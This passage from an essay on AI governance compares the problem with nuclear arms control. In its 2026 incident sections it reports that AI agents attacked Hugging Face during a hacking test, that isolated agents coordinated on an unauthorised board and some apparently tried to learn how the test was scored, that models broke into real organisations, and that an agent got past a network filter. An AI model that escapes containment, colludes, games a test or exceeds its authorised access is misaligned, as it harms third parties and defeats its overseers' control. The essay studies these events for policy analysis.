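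AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, which is scarce and hard to make, while someone who steals a finished AI model needs only computers to run it. In Khanna's CBS interview, the presenter cited warnings from American security agencies that Chinese companies copy American models on an industrial scale. Khanna agreed and said this was a reason to regulate the American models, because some of the safeguards would be copied too.

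The political obstacles look more like those of the early nuclear age. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body. According to one account Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. China might see an American plan to freeze AI development in the same way. Hatz also describes research suggesting that crises briefly make radical proposals respectable, as the bomb did between 1944 and 1951, but none of the major plans from those years succeeded.

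VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026) reports that Khanna thinks a US-China treaty is unlikely soon. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, doubts that Beijing would comply with one. Khanna suggests starting with a working group of experts from both countries, which could develop safety recommendations and ways to enforce them. This is a sensible first step because the two governments can test inspection methods together before either has to rely on them.

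### Safeguards that someone has to pay for

AI companies face the same conflict between safety and cost that delayed improvements to American bombs. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most of these companies as remarkably lax and say that fixing it would put a company at a serious disadvantage against its competitors.

A safeguard can even increase the total danger if it encourages people to move faster. Hatz takes this possibility from a model by Stafford and colleagues. Suppose a new method halves the chance that each release of an AI system causes a disaster, from 4 to 2 per cent. If the company responds by making three releases in the time it once took to make one, the risk over that period rises to about 6 per cent.

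Sharing safeguards with a rival is also hard. The United States considered helping other nuclear powers make their weapons safer. Hatz cites a study by Ding which found that such help depended on trust and on how complex the technology was. A country can explain a simple lock without revealing much, but sharing more complicated safety technology may require each side to reveal how its own systems work. AI safety methods are likely to be complicated too.

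### What did companies learn in 2026?

Events in the summer of 2026 gave some evidence of how AI companies react to a warning. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, concluded that its own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had probably done it. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI published its findings in August in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

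In a separate investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The attack was a failure of containment that nuclear weapons engineers would recognise. Each agent seemed to be isolated behind its own barrier, but once the agents had found a shared channel, hundreds of the barriers failed together. Nobody has shown that the attack came close to killing anyone, so it was not a near miss in the way that Goldsboro was.

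OpenAI responded faster and more openly than armed forces usually did after nuclear accidents and false alarms. It let outsiders investigate within weeks, though it could hardly have kept the attack quiet after the victim announced it. It also paused some training for its newest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

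Its rival Anthropic had a similar problem. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic later halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Problems continued after the pauses. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the training run and then announced a much wider pause on other training, testing and use of its most capable models whenever they had access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to earlier incidents of agents probing American government websites. At the end of the month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model because it did not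 reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

Optimists can reasonably say that a company that gives up a product launch has made a real sacrifice. The American military, by contrast, kept armed bombers in the air for seven years after Goldsboro. But the second failure came only weeks after the first pause ended, so whatever OpenAI had changed was not enough. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and what would count as safe enough to continue. A company under more pressure from investors or competitors might decide differently.

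President Trump also responded, signing an accord at the White House on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

*Ro Khanna Says You Can't Trust Tech Billionaires* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative website Townhall, defends the accord as a way to make companies compete on safety. Khanna had dismissed the planned White House meeting as marketing and asked why anyone should let companies that want to maximise profit decide what is safe. His objection is strong wherever safety costs money and nobody checks. An agreement without penalties can still work when everyone gains by keeping it, as the American and Soviet navies found after 1972. An outside auditor could make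 the accord more useful, provided the auditor can publish bad news and the company cannot choose a more lenient auditor.

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had also agreed in September to begin a dialogue on AI, and the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcement came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Washington and Moscow took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on their hotline. The speed is encouraging, but no one has yet used the channel in an emergency.

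### When the warning might be the disaster

The best argument for optimism is that people learn from scares. Kluth finds hope in the treaties that followed President Kennedy's warning about a nuclear sword of Damocles, and AI companies and governments also changed course after a scare in 2026. A plan for AI does not have to be right at the start if its designers can correct it after each failure.

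Learning from failure works only if the early failures are survivable. Suppose companies need ten serious incidents to learn how to control advanced AI. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being unrecoverable, they have a 90 per cent chance of getting through all ten. If each has a 10 per cent chance, that falls to 35 per cent. At 0.01 per cent, which may overstate the risk from incidents like the one at Hugging Face, learning from failure is clearly a good method.

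Nuclear accidents were mostly survivable for humanity. If a bomb had exploded at Goldsboro, it would have been a catastrophe for North Carolina, but engineers elsewhere could have studied the accident. A faulty bomb also cannot move, build another bomb or hide from the people looking for it. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a developer could lose control of an AI system soon after letting it do research at machine speed. The first serious failure might then leave nobody able to correct it.

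Jensen and Bar Dea (2026), who run the investment firm Bridgewater, have a related worry about politics. They argue that rules will be much harder to impose once the technology has spread and can improve itself, so "we may have only one shot at taking meaningful action". They call for strict regulation even though their firm stands to gain from uninterrupted growth in AI, which makes their view a little more credible.

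Nobody knows whether AI failures will get worse gradually or suddenly. If the change is gradual, the incidents of 2026 are useful practice for larger ones. If it is sudden, success with today's systems is weak evidence about much stronger ones, and a plan that depends on a warning may fail because the warning comes too late.

A designed exit therefore needs evidence of its own, some of which can be collected before anything goes wrong. The United States and China could, for example, hide ten forbidden training runs in their data centres and ask inspectors to find them. Finding nine would be about 2,800 times as likely for inspectors who normally catch 90 per cent of violations as for inspectors who catch 30 per cent. A real cheat might hide a project better than the trial's organisers would. Even so, the trial could provide much stronger evidence than the nuclear record, because in the example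 of the undecided observer, eighty-one years without nuclear war were less than twice as likely with reliable design as without it.
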